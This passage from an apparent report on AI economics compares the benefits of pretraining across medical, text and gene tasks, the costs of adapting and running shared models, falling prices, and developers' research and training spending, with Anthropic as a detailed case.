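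Of 19 pretrained models, 16 ranked above a supervised baseline trained from scratch on the same Indian and American cases. Only two ranked above a baseline trained on Danish scans, and only one of those differences was statistically significant. The Danish baseline also had more stroke cases to train on, 80 instead of 21. Age estimation gives the fairest comparison because the pretrained models and the Danish baseline both had 200 cases. The best model using the competition's own pretraining data was wrong by 11.0 years on average, compared with 13.1 for the Danish baseline and 16.8 for the baseline trained on scans from Boston. On this task, pretraining more than made up for having labels from the wrong country.

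A better ranking did not always mean a useful system. On the tumour task, the same group's best model scored 0.26 on a scale where 1 means its outline matches the expert's exactly. The baseline trained on the Indian cases scored about 0.09. Pretraining nearly tripled the score, but neither model was accurate enough for a hospital to use. Larger models and longer pretraining did not reliably help. Munk and colleagues also point out that the competition cannot measure how useful pretraining is when labels are plentiful.

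Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *A generalizable structural brain MRI foundation model via dual-priority federated pretraining*, pretrained a model on 164,707 scans, tested it on 20 datasets and varied the number of labels. In outlining tasks, the model's advantage over training from scratch grew from 2.9% with all the labels to 8.9% with half and 19.3% with a quarter. For age and other numerical estimates, the advantage was 12.0% with all the labels and 7.3% with a quarter, so scarce labels do not guarantee a larger benefit. One of the public pretrained models in the comparison ranked worse on average than the same kind of network trained from scratch, much as SleepFM did on the headband data.

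### Prompted models and small fine-tuned models for text

For language tasks, few developers now consider training a model from scratch. They usually choose between prompting a large general model, which may require no labelled examples, and fine-tuning a small one such as BERT. Both use self-supervised pretraining, so it isn't evidence against pretraining if the small model performs better. Comparing them tests whether using a large model can replace labelling data for a small one.

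Pecher, Srba and Bielikova (2024), in *Comparing Specialised Small and General Large Language Models on Text Classification*, measured how many labelled examples small models need to match large ones. Across eight models and eight tasks, the average was about 100, though tasks with only two possible answers required considerably more. By this measure, a large general model saves a builder about 100 labels on a typical text classification task, which one person could produce in a day or so.

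Large models have improved since, but small ones remain competitive at sorting text into fixed categories. According to *The Embedder's Dilemma* (2026), Bucher and Martini found in 2024 that fine-tuned small models beat the leading prompted models on every task they tried, by 5 to more than 75 points. *The Embedder's Dilemma* also found that models prompted without examples lost to a simple method that looks up the labelled texts most similar to a new one. *Cost-Aware Model Selection for Text Classification* (2026) reports that fine-tuned models from the BERT family matched or beat GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, even when the prompts included examples.

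The results were much closer in *Reading Anxiety or Reading the Label?* (September 2026), which compared models at detecting anxiety in social media posts. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 scored 0.846 with only an instruction, ahead of every fine-tuned model. A version of BERT further pretrained on mental-health text scored 0.831, ordinary BERT 0.824, and a fine-tuned 3-billion-weight model from the Qwen family 0.812. OpenAI's GPT-5.6-luna came last with 0.806. Whether labels were still worth collecting therefore depended on which large model a builder would otherwise use, and even Claude Sonnet 5 led ordinary BERT, which has 110 million weights, by only about two points.

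Labelled data seems to help more when the categories are finer. *Decision Models for Multilingual Emotion Classification* (2026) reviews earlier studies and notes that prompted models come close to fine-tuned ones at telling positive text from negative, but fall behind when they must choose among detailed emotions. One plausible reason is that people mostly agree on what "positive" means, while the line between annoyance and anger depends on who labelled the data, and a model can learn those people's habits only from their examples. All of these tests use fixed categories, so they provide little evidence about tasks like drafting a contract or answering open questions, which a small BERT model could not do.

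### Gene activity, where simple baselines held up

Biologists have built foundation models that learn from measurements of gene activity in individual cells. They hope these models can predict how switching off one gene affects all the others, which could replace some laboratory experiments. *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines* (Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders, 2025) compared five such models and two other deep-learning systems with deliberately simple methods. One of these methods, for example, predicts the effect of changing two genes at once by adding up the effects of changing each gene alone. None of the seven systems did better than the simple methods.

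Other tests had similar results. *Pre-Registered External Evaluation Yields a Consistent Partial-Replication Category* (2026) cites a study by Boiarsky and colleagues in which logistic regression, a standard statistical method, was competitive with two foundation models at identifying cell types. *What Makes a Representation Good for Single-Cell Perturbation Prediction?* (2026) suggests that pretrained models fail on altered genes because they retain little information about the effects of such changes, though its own purpose-built model beat several simple methods. *Harmonised benchmarking of foundation models for single-cell and spatial transcriptomics* (2026) found that models good at grouping similar cells were not necessarily good at predicting how cells would respond. Learning what cells normally look like may teach a model little about what happens when they are altered.

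On most of the published tests, large pretrained models have not beaten simply adding two numbers together. *Representation learning of single-cell RNA-seq data*, a review of the field, notes that foundation models do better on the measures used in several newer tests, and considers the question undecided.

### Conditions for a large saving

Pretraining saves the most labelled data when a builder has few examples, and the saving can disappear as the number of examples grows. In *Cross-functional transferability in universal machine learning interatomic potentials*, Huang, Deng and colleagues (2025) estimated where it disappears for models that predict the energy of materials and the forces between their atoms. They pretrained on less accurate physics calculations, which take less computation, and fine-tuned on more accurate ones. The economic logic is the same as for self-supervised pretraining,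 although this pretraining was supervised. With 1,000 of the more accurate examples, the pretrained model beat one trained from scratch on 10,000. Extrapolating the trend, they expected the advantage to disappear at about 720,000 examples for energies and 317,000 for forces.

Pretraining also adds little on easier tasks, where a small network already does nearly as well as possible. Li and colleagues compared eight ECG foundation models with 14 networks trained from scratch, using a score on which 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. On a collection of standard ECG readings, a network with only 451,000 weights and no pretraining scored 0.919, and the best foundation model scored 0.925. For predicting which patients would die, the best scores were 0.773 without pretraining and 0.863 with it. Cardiologists have long known which shapes in an ECG indicate the standard diagnoses, and a small network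 can evidently learn them from the labels alone. Signs of approaching death are presumably subtler, so pretraining on millions of other ECGs helps more.

Similarity between the pretraining data and the task is harder to judge in advance. SleepFM's pretraining data covered the right subject but came from the wrong equipment, and the gene models were pretrained on the right cells but learned little about interventions. A builder can get some idea from a small trial. Hernandez and colleagues suggest fine-tuning on 1% and then 10% of the existing data before deciding whether to collect more. Training a simple model on the same samples would also show whether pretraining helps at all.

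Even a model trained without labelled examples needs some for testing, and telling whether it is right 90% or 95% of the time takes hundreds. The FOMO25 organisers supplied 21 labelled cases to train each model to detect strokes and used another 400 to check the results.

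## What it costs to adapt a pretrained model and run it

Even when pretraining transfers well to a task, sharing a model saves money only if adapting it costs much less than building a separate system. The computing for adaptation is often very cheap. Most of the cost is people's time and, once an application has many users, running the model.

### Prompting and retrieval

Prompting costs the least to set up, since a builder only has to write instructions, add worked examples if they help, and test the result. But the model processes the whole prompt on every call (each request sent to it), and the builder pays for that every time. If a developer charges $1 per million input tokens, 50 examples of 60 tokens each (3,000 tokens in total) add 0.3 cents to each call, or $3,000 over a million calls. Many developers reduce this cost by charging less for text that repeats from one call to the next.

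Retrieval gives the model facts it did not learn in pretraining, such as an insurer's current policy terms. A program splits the insurer's documents into passages and computes a vector for each one. When a customer asks a question, the program finds the passages whose vectors are closest to the question's vector and adds them to the prompt. Five passages of 400 tokens each would add 0.2 cents per call at the same price. Staff can correct an outdated answer by replacing a document, without any training. However, someone has to control who can see which documents, check that the search finds the right passage, and keep the documents current, because a model that receives last year's policy will probably answer from it.

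### Low-rank adaptation

Some behaviour is hard to produce with a prompt, such as sorting complaints into 200 categories that only one company uses. Fine-tuning can teach it from examples, and low-rank adaptation (LoRA) makes fine-tuning much cheaper by leaving the pretrained weights alone and training a small addition to them. For a table of pretrained weights W₀, Hu, Shen and colleagues proposed in *LoRA* (2021) to use:

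W′ = W₀ + BA

W₀ has d rows and k columns, B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns. The product BA is the same size as W₀, so a program can add the two together. The rank, r, is small. B starts as all zeros, so the model behaves exactly like the pretrained model until training changes B.

In GPT-3, W₀ can be a table of 12,288 by 12,288 weights, or about 151 million. With a rank of 4, A reduces an input of 12,288 numbers to four, and B expands those four back into 12,288, which are added to the original output. A and B contain 49,152 weights each, or 98,304 together. Hu and colleagues adapted two such tables in each layer, so they trained 196,608 weights for each layer of about 1.8 billion, or roughly one for every 9,200.

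LoRA saves a lot of memory, because a training program has to store extra numbers for every weight it adjusts. For GPT-3, Hu and colleagues reduced the memory needed for training from 1.2 terabytes to 350 gigabytes. The file for each task shrank from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes, so 100 adapted versions would take up 354 gigabytes, including the shared model, instead of 35 terabytes. Computation falls by much less. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* (2025) explains that full fine-tuning performs three large multiplications for each table of weights: one to compute the output, one to pass the error back to earlier layers, and one to work out how to change the weights. LoRA replaces only the last of these with something much smaller, so it still needs about two-thirds of the computation.

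In experiments on Llama and Qwen models with ranks from 1 to 512, Thinking Machines found that LoRA matched full fine-tuning on small and medium-sized datasets, but learned more slowly when there was more to learn than the added weights could hold. It also did worse when applied only to a model's attention tables, which combine information from different words, as Hu and colleagues had done. Adapting every table in an 8-billion-weight Llama model at rank 256 means training 700 million weights, nearly a tenth of the model, so not every use of LoRA trains as few weights as it did with GPT-3.

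Models adapted with LoRA and with full fine-tuning may also differ even when their scores are similar. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues, 2025) reports that the two methods change a model's weights in structurally very different ways. A builder who tests an adapted model only on its target task may miss changes in how it handles other requests.

### Full fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

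Full fine-tuning is worth considering when a builder has a very large amount of task data. Fully fine-tuning GPT-3, though, takes 1.2 terabytes of memory, which would fill 15 chips with 80 gigabytes each, compared with five for LoRA. Full fine-tuning also gives up some of the benefit of sharing a model after training. A server can hold one base model and many LoRA additions, and can use several of them at once for different customers. Each fully fine-tuned model needs its own complete copy of the weights in memory, even if it gets only a few requests an hour.

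Reinforcement learning on the task usually costs even more, because the model has to generate its own training material. In one of Thinking Machines' experiments, a model attempted about 10,000 mathematics problems 32 times each, or about 320,000 attempts in all. If each attempt were 2,000 tokens long, the model would write 640 million tokens. Each attempt provides only about one bit of information, which is whether the answer was right. That explains why LoRA at rank 1, with 3 million trained weights, learned as well as full fine-tuning in these experiments. Training fewer weights does little to reduce the main cost of generating the attempts.

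The builder also needs a reliable way to score each attempt. A program can check the answer to a mathematics problem, but judging 320,000 draft contracts would require either an impractical number of lawyers or another model, whose judgements someone would have to check. The model must also succeed at least occasionally at the start, because this kind of training works by reinforcing successful attempts.

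### A $3 training run and the work around it

Xu and colleagues use *LOLA* (2024), a paper by Ye, Yoganarasimhan and Zheng on choosing news headlines, to illustrate the gap between computing costs and total costs. One LoRA run on Llama-3-8B, a model with 8 billion weights, took about two hours on a single chip and cost about $3. LoRA needed 30 gigabytes of memory, while full fine-tuning would have needed more than 100, too much for that chip. But *LOLA* rates the effort of the LoRA method as "High" because of the engineering needed to train and deploy the model and, as Xu and colleagues point out, does not estimate the cost of that labour.

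At $100 an hour, $3 pays for less than two minutes of an engineer's time. The invented example earlier assumed that adapting a shared model to one task costs $20,000, and that each later move to a new model costs $5,000. At the same hourly rate, those amounts pay for 200 hours and 50 hours, which a builder might spend like this:

| Work | Hours for the first version | Hours for a move to a new model |
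|---|---|---|
| Preparing data | 60 | 5 |
| Writing prompts or training the model | 10 | 10 |
| Evaluation | 50 | 20 |
| Integration with other software | 60 | 10 |
| Setting up monitoring | 20 | 5 |

Even 20 training runs would add only $60, so doubling LoRA's efficiency would save this builder $30, while a tool that halved the integration work would save $3,000.

Data preparation includes finding suitable examples, removing duplicates and private information, and settling cases where two people gave different labels. Evaluation begins with deciding what counts as a good answer. Writing correct answers for 400 test cases at three minutes each takes 20 hours. A program can then grade any later model in minutes if the task is to choose a category, but if the task is to write a letter to a customer, people have to read the new letters every time the model changes.

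Integration connects the model to the software people already use. For a complaints system, engineers have to give the model access to customer records, make its output fit the fields in a database, and decide what happens when it is slow or returns something unusable. Much of this work would also be necessary with a model trained from scratch, so reusing a pretrained model doesn't avoid it. If integration accounts for $6,000 of a $20,000 adaptation, it would cost a similar amount with a model trained from scratch, and the saving comes entirely from the other items.

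Monitoring continues for as long as the application is in use, because customers may start asking about a new product, or a change elsewhere in the company may remove information the model relied on. Checking 100 answers a week at two minutes each takes about 173 hours a year, or about $17,300 at $100 an hour. Over several years, this checking could easily cost more than the first version.

The cost also depends on how much quality a builder wants. In their economic model, Xu and colleagues assume that the cost of adaptation rises with the square of quality, so doubling quality quadruples the cost. This is a theoretical assumption, but it is plausible that the last errors are the most expensive to remove. An assistant that drafts replies for staff to check can make mistakes that would be unacceptable if it sent the replies itself.

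### When the underlying model changes

A builder may move to a new model because it is better or cheaper, or may have to move because the developer has withdrawn the old one. LoRA files generally don't carry over, because they were trained as corrections to one particular set of weights. Prompts can be reused, but the new model may respond to them differently, so the builder has to test them again.

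Xu and colleagues describe a relatively easy switch from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B to a model that DeepSeek built on top of it. Both models have the same internal design and work with the same free training software, so a builder could keep the software and most of the routines for processing data and testing results. The builder would still have to change the model's settings, retrain any LoRA additions, pay for the computing and check the finished application. LlamaFactory, a free program for fine-tuning more than 100 language models, also makes some of this work reusable across less closely related models.

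A team that has downloaded a model's weights can keep running it after the developer stops supporting it, and can choose when to switch to another model. But Xu and colleagues note that what a team has learned about one family of models may not carry over to another, even if the weights are public.

The typical cost of switching models is still uncertain. Xu and colleagues propose an experiment that would give similar teams different amounts of practice with one model, then have them adapt either that model or a competitor's to a new task. Researchers would record the teams' hours and computing separately. Most of the evidence so far comes from opinion surveys. In a 2025 survey by McKinsey and two foundations, which Xu and colleagues cite, 60% of technology decision-makers reported lower implementation costs with open-source AI, and 46% reported lower maintenance costs. But 48% of respondents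 favoured proprietary tools because they produced useful results sooner. The survey recorded respondents' impressions rather than their actual spending.

### Renting a general model or running a dedicated one

Every use requires inference, so a small difference in the price per call can eventually add up to more than the one-off cost of adaptation. Builders often have to choose between renting a large general model and setting up a small one of their own, which can be just as accurate for classifying text.

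In a hypothetical example, a small dedicated model costs $60,000 to set up and $0.0005 per call to run, while a rented general model costs $0.004 per call and nothing to set up. Each call to the dedicated model saves $0.0035, so it becomes cheaper overall after about 17.1 million calls. A company that makes 100,000 calls a day would reach that point in less than six months, while one that makes 10,000 a day would take more than four and a half years.

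Now suppose that the rental price falls while the dedicated model's costs stay the same:

| Rental price per call | Calls before the dedicated model is cheaper |
|---|---|
| $0.004 | 17.1 million |
| $0.002 | 40 million |
| $0.001 | 120 million |
| $0.0004 | Never |

After a tenfold price cut, renting costs $0.0001 less per call than running the dedicated model. The builder could then never recover the $60,000 it had already spent, because every call to the dedicated model would add to the loss.

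The $0.0005 running cost also assumes that the builder keeps its hardware busy. The $3 price for two hours in *LOLA* implies that the chip costs $1.50 an hour, or $36 a day, used or not. A builder would need 72,000 calls a day to bring the cost down to $0.0005 per call. At 10,000 calls a day, each would cost $0.0036, almost as much as renting at the original price. A developer that rents out a model can fill its chips with requests from thousands of customers, which gives general models an economy of scale in use as well as in pretraining.

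A builder may still prefer its own model for other reasons, such as keeping confidential records on its own computers or getting faster answers from a smaller network. The calculation also changes if the builder already has labelled data and servers, because set-up would then cost less than $60,000.

### How quickly prices are falling

Builders who are willing to change models can realistically expect a tenfold price cut. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) estimated for Epoch AI that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen about 13-fold a year. They looked for the cheapest way to reach fixed scores on five tests of mathematics, science and games. In January 2025, one of OpenAI's o3 models could score 75% on a test of PhD-level science for about $0.30 a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did as well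 for $0.0004 a question, a 725-fold fall.

Prices fall fastest soon after a model first reaches a given level of performance, at a rate equivalent to 75-fold a year. Two years later, the decline slows to about 4.7-fold a year. Roodman and Bye suggest that developers can briefly charge extra for a new ability before competitors catch up. A builder whose task older models already handle well can therefore expect smaller savings than average. *The Price of Progress* (2025), by Gundlach and colleagues, estimates that prices fall five- to tenfold a year. The rate also depends on the task. The paper cites earlier work in which the cost of solving problems fell 24.5-fold a year on one mathematics test but only 3.2-fold on another.

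Builders who stay with the same model get almost none of the benefit of falling prices. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) collected 21,024 list prices and found that models already on sale became only about 7% cheaper per token each year between January 2025 and July 2026. After adjusting for capability, Zhu estimated that prices fell by about 40% a year, with a range of 10% to 59%. All of that decline came from new models that could do more for a similar price. The adjusted price did not fall in the first seven months of 2026.

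A fall of 40% a year is far less than 13-fold, but the two figures measure different things. Zhu estimated the price of a token across the range of models on sale, whereas Epoch AI tracked the lowest cost of answering a test question, which also falls when a model needs fewer tokens. Zhu could not establish that the quality-adjusted price per completed task had fallen. But the data on tokens per task could not test the 13-fold estimate, because they covered only 14 of the 87 models that Epoch AI had identified as the cheapest at some level of performance. Zhu's prices also leave out the discounts that large customers negotiate.

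These results can change whether renting or owning is cheaper. Suppose the company with 100,000 calls a day starts by renting at $0.004 per call and moves every three months to a model that does the same job for 47% less, the quarterly rate behind Epoch AI's annual figure. The dedicated model would save about $32,000 in the first quarter, $15,000 in the second, $6,000 in the third and less than $1,000 in the fourth. After that, renting would be cheaper. These savings total about $53,000, so the dedicated model would never recover its $60,000 cost. At a constant rental price, it would do so within six months. But if each of the renter's three moves cost $5,000, the dedicated model would be about $8,000 ahead at the end of the year.

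### Why total bills can still rise

A company's bill is the number of tasks multiplied by the tokens per task and the price per token. Suppose the price per token falls tenfold. If the company replaces a chatbot that answers in one step with an agent that reads files, uses other software and retries after failures, each task might need 20 times as many tokens. If staff also give the agent three times as many tasks, the bill rises sixfold. A company may also choose the newest and most expensive model for work that an older one could do.

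*Frontier AI faces pricing reckoning as token volume explodes 25-fold* (Martindale, 2026) reports a 25-fold rise in the number of tokens used. The price per token would have to fall by 96% to keep total spending from growing. The way developers charge has made this growth more visible to customers. Under a fixed licence, a company pays the same amount however much its employees use a model. *Why AI Spending Is Soaring* (Daly, 2026) reports that prices based on use have replaced such licences and driven up corporate spending.

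Cawley (2026) reports in *Over half of businesses admit they're facing significantly higher AI costs* that most businesses underestimated their costs even as tokens became cheaper. Kelly (2026), in *'AI's price tag is starting to shape its path through the enterprise'*, cites research by Cloudera which found that 89% of organisations had scaled back or redesigned AI plans in 2026 because of token costs. That figure combines companies that gave up on a project with those that only redesigned one, perhaps by choosing a cheaper model. Cloudera also has a commercial interest in the subject because it sells data and AI software. Neither result shows that adapting a shared model costs as much as building a separate system, since a company can exceed its budget because a tool is useful and its employees use it constantly.

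Few reports give actual amounts. Blake (2026) writes in *AI Spending Cuts Hit Apple and Big Tech Engineers* that Apple reduced the daily AI allowance of some engineers from $300 to $200 in October. If the figure is right, an engineer who used the full $200 on 230 working days would cost Apple $46,000 a year, more than twice the $20,000 assumed above for an entire adaptation. But the allowance is a limit rather than average spending, and it covers engineers' own use of AI tools, not the cost of building an application for customers.

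Blake also reports that AT&T cut the cost of some advanced tasks by up to 56% by sending requests to cheaper models when those were good enough. The company reportedly wants open-source models to handle 60% to 70% of its use, up from 40%. Routing requests adds to the work of adaptation, however, because engineers have to test several models on each kind of request and repeat the tests whenever a model changes.

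## What the developer of the shared model has to spend

When many builders reuse one model, its developer has to pay for the work they no longer do. This fixed cost was $100 million in the earlier hypothetical example. Leading developers now spend far more, and only a small part of the total goes to the computation that produces the finished model.

### Pricing a training run

The computing cost of a training run depends on how many arithmetic operations it takes, how fast the chips could perform them, how much of that speed the run achieves, and what a chip costs per hour. For Epoch AI, Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, combine these as follows:

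Cost = operations / (peak speed × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

Peak speed is in operations per second, and 3,600 is the number of seconds in an hour.

The number of operations depends on the size of the model and its training set. Like full fine-tuning, pretraining performs three large multiplications for each table of weights. For every token, each multiplication takes about two operations per weight, one to multiply and one to add, so the three together take about six. A model that applies 400 billion weights to each of 40 trillion tokens therefore needs about 10²⁶ operations, a 1 followed by 26 zeros.

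Denain and Wu use the peak speed of Nvidia's H800 chip, 989 trillion operations per second. They assume that pretraining achieves 15% to 35% of this speed and that a chip rents for $1.50 to $3.00 an hour. At 25% and $2, a run of 10²⁶ operations takes 112 million chip-hours and costs about $225 million. With 100,000 chips, it would last 47 days. Across both ranges, the cost varies from $120 million to $562 million, so an outsider who knows the exact number of operations can still be far off on the cost. At 25% and $2, the $100 million in the earlier example would pay for about 4.5 × 10²⁵ operations.

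Each operation costs more in reinforcement learning because much of the time goes to generating attempts, which uses chips less efficiently. Denain and Wu assume a utilisation of 5% to 20% in their main text and 1% to 10% in their appendix. At 5%, which is within both ranges, 10²⁵ operations would cost about $112 million, half the price of the pretraining run above for a tenth of the operations.

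### How the cost of the largest runs has grown

*How much does it cost to train frontier AI models?* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) estimated that the cost of the final training run for leading models had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016 (95% confidence interval 2.0 to 3.1). At that rate, costs rise about 1,100-fold in eight years. The estimate covered hardware depreciation and energy for 45 models, each among the ten that used the most computation at the time of its release. Pricing the same runs at cloud rental rates gave similar growth but costs about twice as high. If the trend continued, the largest runs would cost more than $1 billion by 2027.

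More recent disclosures from Anthropic suggest that a leading model can cost much less than that. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, wrote that algorithmic progress has dominated recent gains in capability. He added that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the state of the art, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of the company, said that many took far fewer, according to the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026).

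At the middle values above, pretraining such a model would cost less than $225 million. A developer evidently does not need to spend 2.4 times as much on each year's final run to produce a better model. The 2024 forecast could still come true, because it was about the largest runs, and Kaplan's statement covers most but not all Claude models and no other company's models.

One source of this progress is better training data. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models on different combinations of the public datasets and published model designs of each year from 2019 to 2025. Newer data reduced the computation needed for a given test score by a factor of 12.0, and newer designs by a factor of 3.7. Their largest runs took 10¹⁹ operations, ten million times fewer than the example above, and their tests were fairly easy, so the proportions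 could differ for a leading model.

Post-training is another source of capability. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) gives Kaplan's figures for OpenAI's GPT-4o, o1 and o3. They were almost equally good at predicting text after pretraining, but scored 127, 142.5 and 149 on Anthropic's index of general capability. GPT-4.5 predicted text better than any of them but scored only 137. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also had nearly identical pretraining results, but scored 130, 133 and 140. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) notes that the evaluation settings differed, so small differences in the index may mean little. The 22-point difference between GPT-4o and o3 is harder to dismiss. If models like these share a pretrained base, which their similar results suggest but do not prove, a developer can spread the cost of one pretraining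 run over several products.

AI development remains expensive. Kaplan still considers computing perhaps the most important resource for AI research, and a company that can train a good model with fewer operations can run more experiments on the chips it frees up.

### Why the final run is a small part of the cost

Before a developer starts its final training run, its researchers train many smaller models to compare designs and mixtures of data. They generate artificial training text, repeat promising experiments at larger scales, and sometimes complete a model that the company never releases. Denain and Wu define the final run as all the computation that went into a released model itself, including its post-training. They estimated how much of three companies' computing budgets for research and development (R&D) went to final runs:

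| Developer | Period | R&D computing | Share spent on final runs | Implied cost of final runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | $480 million |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | $32 million |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | $27 million |

The Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai had to publish their R&D computing costs when they sold shares in Hong Kong in January 2026. OpenAI's total is an earlier Epoch AI estimate. Denain and Wu calculated the cost of the final runs by applying the formula above to the number of operations for each released model, which they took from Epoch AI's database or estimated. They repeated the calculation 50,000 times with different values for utilisation and rental price. They compared each Chinese company's spending with the models it released about three months later, because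 a company pays for development before it releases a model.

The result for MiniMax is especially uncertain because much of it depends on a single video generator, Hailuo 02, which Denain and Wu estimate cost between $5 million and $51 million to train. Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's share falls to 12.2% (90% confidence interval: 6.4% to 23.5%), but that figure is too low because the total still includes the research behind Hailuo. Z.ai's total includes only computing services bought from other companies. If Z.ai also did research on its own hardware, its true share is below 12.3%.

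The shares also measure spending. Chips sit idle more often during experiments, when jobs fail or researchers stop to look at results, so final runs probably account for a larger share of computing operations than of spending.

Three companies are too few to establish what share of R&D computing normally goes to final runs, but the main finding does not depend on precise numbers. Even if MiniMax's true share were twice the estimate, more than half of its R&D computing would have gone to other work. The differences between the companies are much harder to interpret. A company behind the leaders can learn from them which ideas work, so it should need fewer experiments and use a larger share of its computing for final runs, but this prediction fits only MiniMax and not Z.ai.

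### What a low headline cost leaves out

Because of this distinction, a developer can report a surprisingly low training cost without misstating it. When the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced its V3 model in December 2024, it reported a training cost of about $5.6 million, based on 2.788 million hours on H800 chips at $2 an hour. Many people took this as the cost of developing the model, although DeepSeek had stated that the figure excluded earlier research and experiments.

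DeepSeek did not publish the cost of that earlier work. If the final run made up the same share of R&D computing as at MiniMax, all of DeepSeek's R&D computing for the model would have cost about $25 million. At OpenAI's share, it would have cost about $58 million. Neither amount includes salaries. The published cost of the final run is still a useful estimate of what a skilled team would pay to repeat that run, once it knew which design, data and settings to use. A company that can learn these from others may therefore develop a comparable model for much less than the first company spent.

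### Anthropic's spending on research and on customers

Anthropic's computing costs rose from $433 million in all of 2023 to nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to Josh You's *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, written for Epoch AI. OpenAI's spending has tripled each year, and Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI chip users explorer* reports that the company committed to about $50 billion of computing for 2026.

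These totals combine the fixed cost of research with the marginal cost of inference for customers. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus it filed in October before selling shares to the public, makes it possible to separate them. The company spent $8.9 billion on computing in the first half of 2026. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) reports that most of this went to R&D and less than a third, or under $3 billion, to serving customers.

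Even that research spending was many times the cost of any likely final run. Half of $8.9 billion is $4.45 billion, enough for almost 20 of the $225 million runs in the example above. Anthropic released far fewer than 20 models of that size in six months, and Kaplan's statement implies that most of the models it did release were smaller.

Anthropic spent more on computing in the third quarter than in the previous two quarters combined. In *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal*, Dina (2026) puts the cost at $9.9 billion, or 58% of revenue, up from 48% in the second quarter.

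Anthropic bought $5.0 billion of the computing under short-term agreements, which it said cost significantly more than its long-term contracts, so the models had not necessarily become less efficient. The price of a chip-hour in the formula can therefore depend on how well a company predicted its needs, because it has to rent any missing capacity at a high price and pay for any chips it ordered but doesn't need.

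### Data, staff, post-training and safety work

Collecting public web pages costs little, but copyright holders increasingly expect payment. Google's 2024 agreement to use posts from the discussion site Reddit is reportedly worth about $60 million a year. OpenAI's agreement with News Corp, which publishes *The Wall Street Journal*, is reportedly worth about $250 million over five years, though part of that pays for showing articles in ChatGPT's answers.

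Using material without permission can cost more. In September 2025, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate libraries, or about $3,000 for each of some 500,000 books. The settlement was more than six times the cost of the example training run. The judge had already ruled that training on the books was lawful but keeping pirated copies was not, so the settlement does not set a price for training on books in general. Other courts may rule differently on training, so developers face a potential cost they cannot calculate in advance.

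Data can remain useful longer than the model trained on it. If a licence allows repeated use, the developer can train later models on the same text, which spreads its cost over several generations. Much of the work of cleaning and selecting data can also be reused, so its cost is spread in the same way.

Staff are another large expense. Cottier and colleagues estimated in 2024 that R&D staff accounted for 29% to 49% of the development cost of four models, including GPT-3 and GPT-4, with chips and other hardware at 47% to 67% and energy at 2% to 6%. Dina reports that Anthropic's staff cost $1.711 billion in the third quarter of 2026, more than three times as much as a year earlier. About $1.1 billion of that was paid in shares. Staff costs were still only about a sixth of the computing bill, which suggests that spending on hardware has grown much faster than payroll. The two sets of figures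 aren't fully comparable, because Anthropic's totals also include inference and employees who do not work on research.

Post-training involves several of these costs because it needs both computing and human labour. Developers seldom publish these amounts separately. Denain and Wu count the computing for a released model's post-training as part of its final run, and the cost of failed post-training experiments is somewhere in the remainder.

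In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, Anthropic estimated that safety work used 6% of its AI research computing from 13 to 20 July (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*, 2026). One week may not be typical, and the figure excludes the salaries of the people who design and interpret the tests. But if a company spent $5 billion a quarter on research computing, 6% would be $300 million, more than the cost of the whole example training run.

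Safety work can also delay a model. Faisal reports that in late November Anthropic postponed pretraining its next model by six weeks, citing concerns about AI systems improving themselves. The cost of such a delay depends on what the company does with its chips in the meantime. If it can use them to run experiments or serve customers, it loses mainly the income it would have earned from releasing the model sooner.

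### How quickly a model loses value

A model's weights do not wear out, but customers can leave as soon as a competitor offers something better. Newer models quickly make a given level of performance cheaper, while the list prices of older ones hardly fall (see the previous section). An old model therefore probably loses most of its value to the developer because customers switch to a new one, rather than because the developer cuts its price.

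A developer's own new model may reduce its revenue. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports that lower prices on new model versions and contractual discounts together reduced Anthropic's revenue by about $600 million (about 5% of second-quarter revenue) between the second and third quarters. Anthropic did not say how much came from each, so the $600 million is an upper limit on the effect of the lower prices.

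Competitors' models also affect a developer's revenue. Anthropic's revenue grew by 47% in the third quarter, after growing by 144% in the second. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, attributes the slowdown partly to customers' dislike of several Claude Opus models while OpenAI's Astra was impressive. Customers may also use AI less in the summer, and no company can keep more than doubling its sales every three months. If Mowshowitz is right, a period of weaker models slowed Anthropic's growth but did not reduce its sales.

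Better pretrained models may now be arriving sooner. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) examines how well 13 OpenAI models predicted text from the company's own code. The measured error fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, then by about 0.156 a year, roughly seven times as fast. Radar Digital notes that tests of the models' abilities did not show a similar acceleration. Customers pay for those abilities rather than for accurate prediction, so a model's useful life may not have shortened nearly as much.

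Developers also replace models before customers see them. 机器之心 reports that Anthropic's charts include three unreleased models, from August, September and November 2026, and that the November model is clearly more capable than Claude Fable 5.2, the company's best public model. Anthropic can still use them in its own research, so the money it spent on them is not necessarily wasted.

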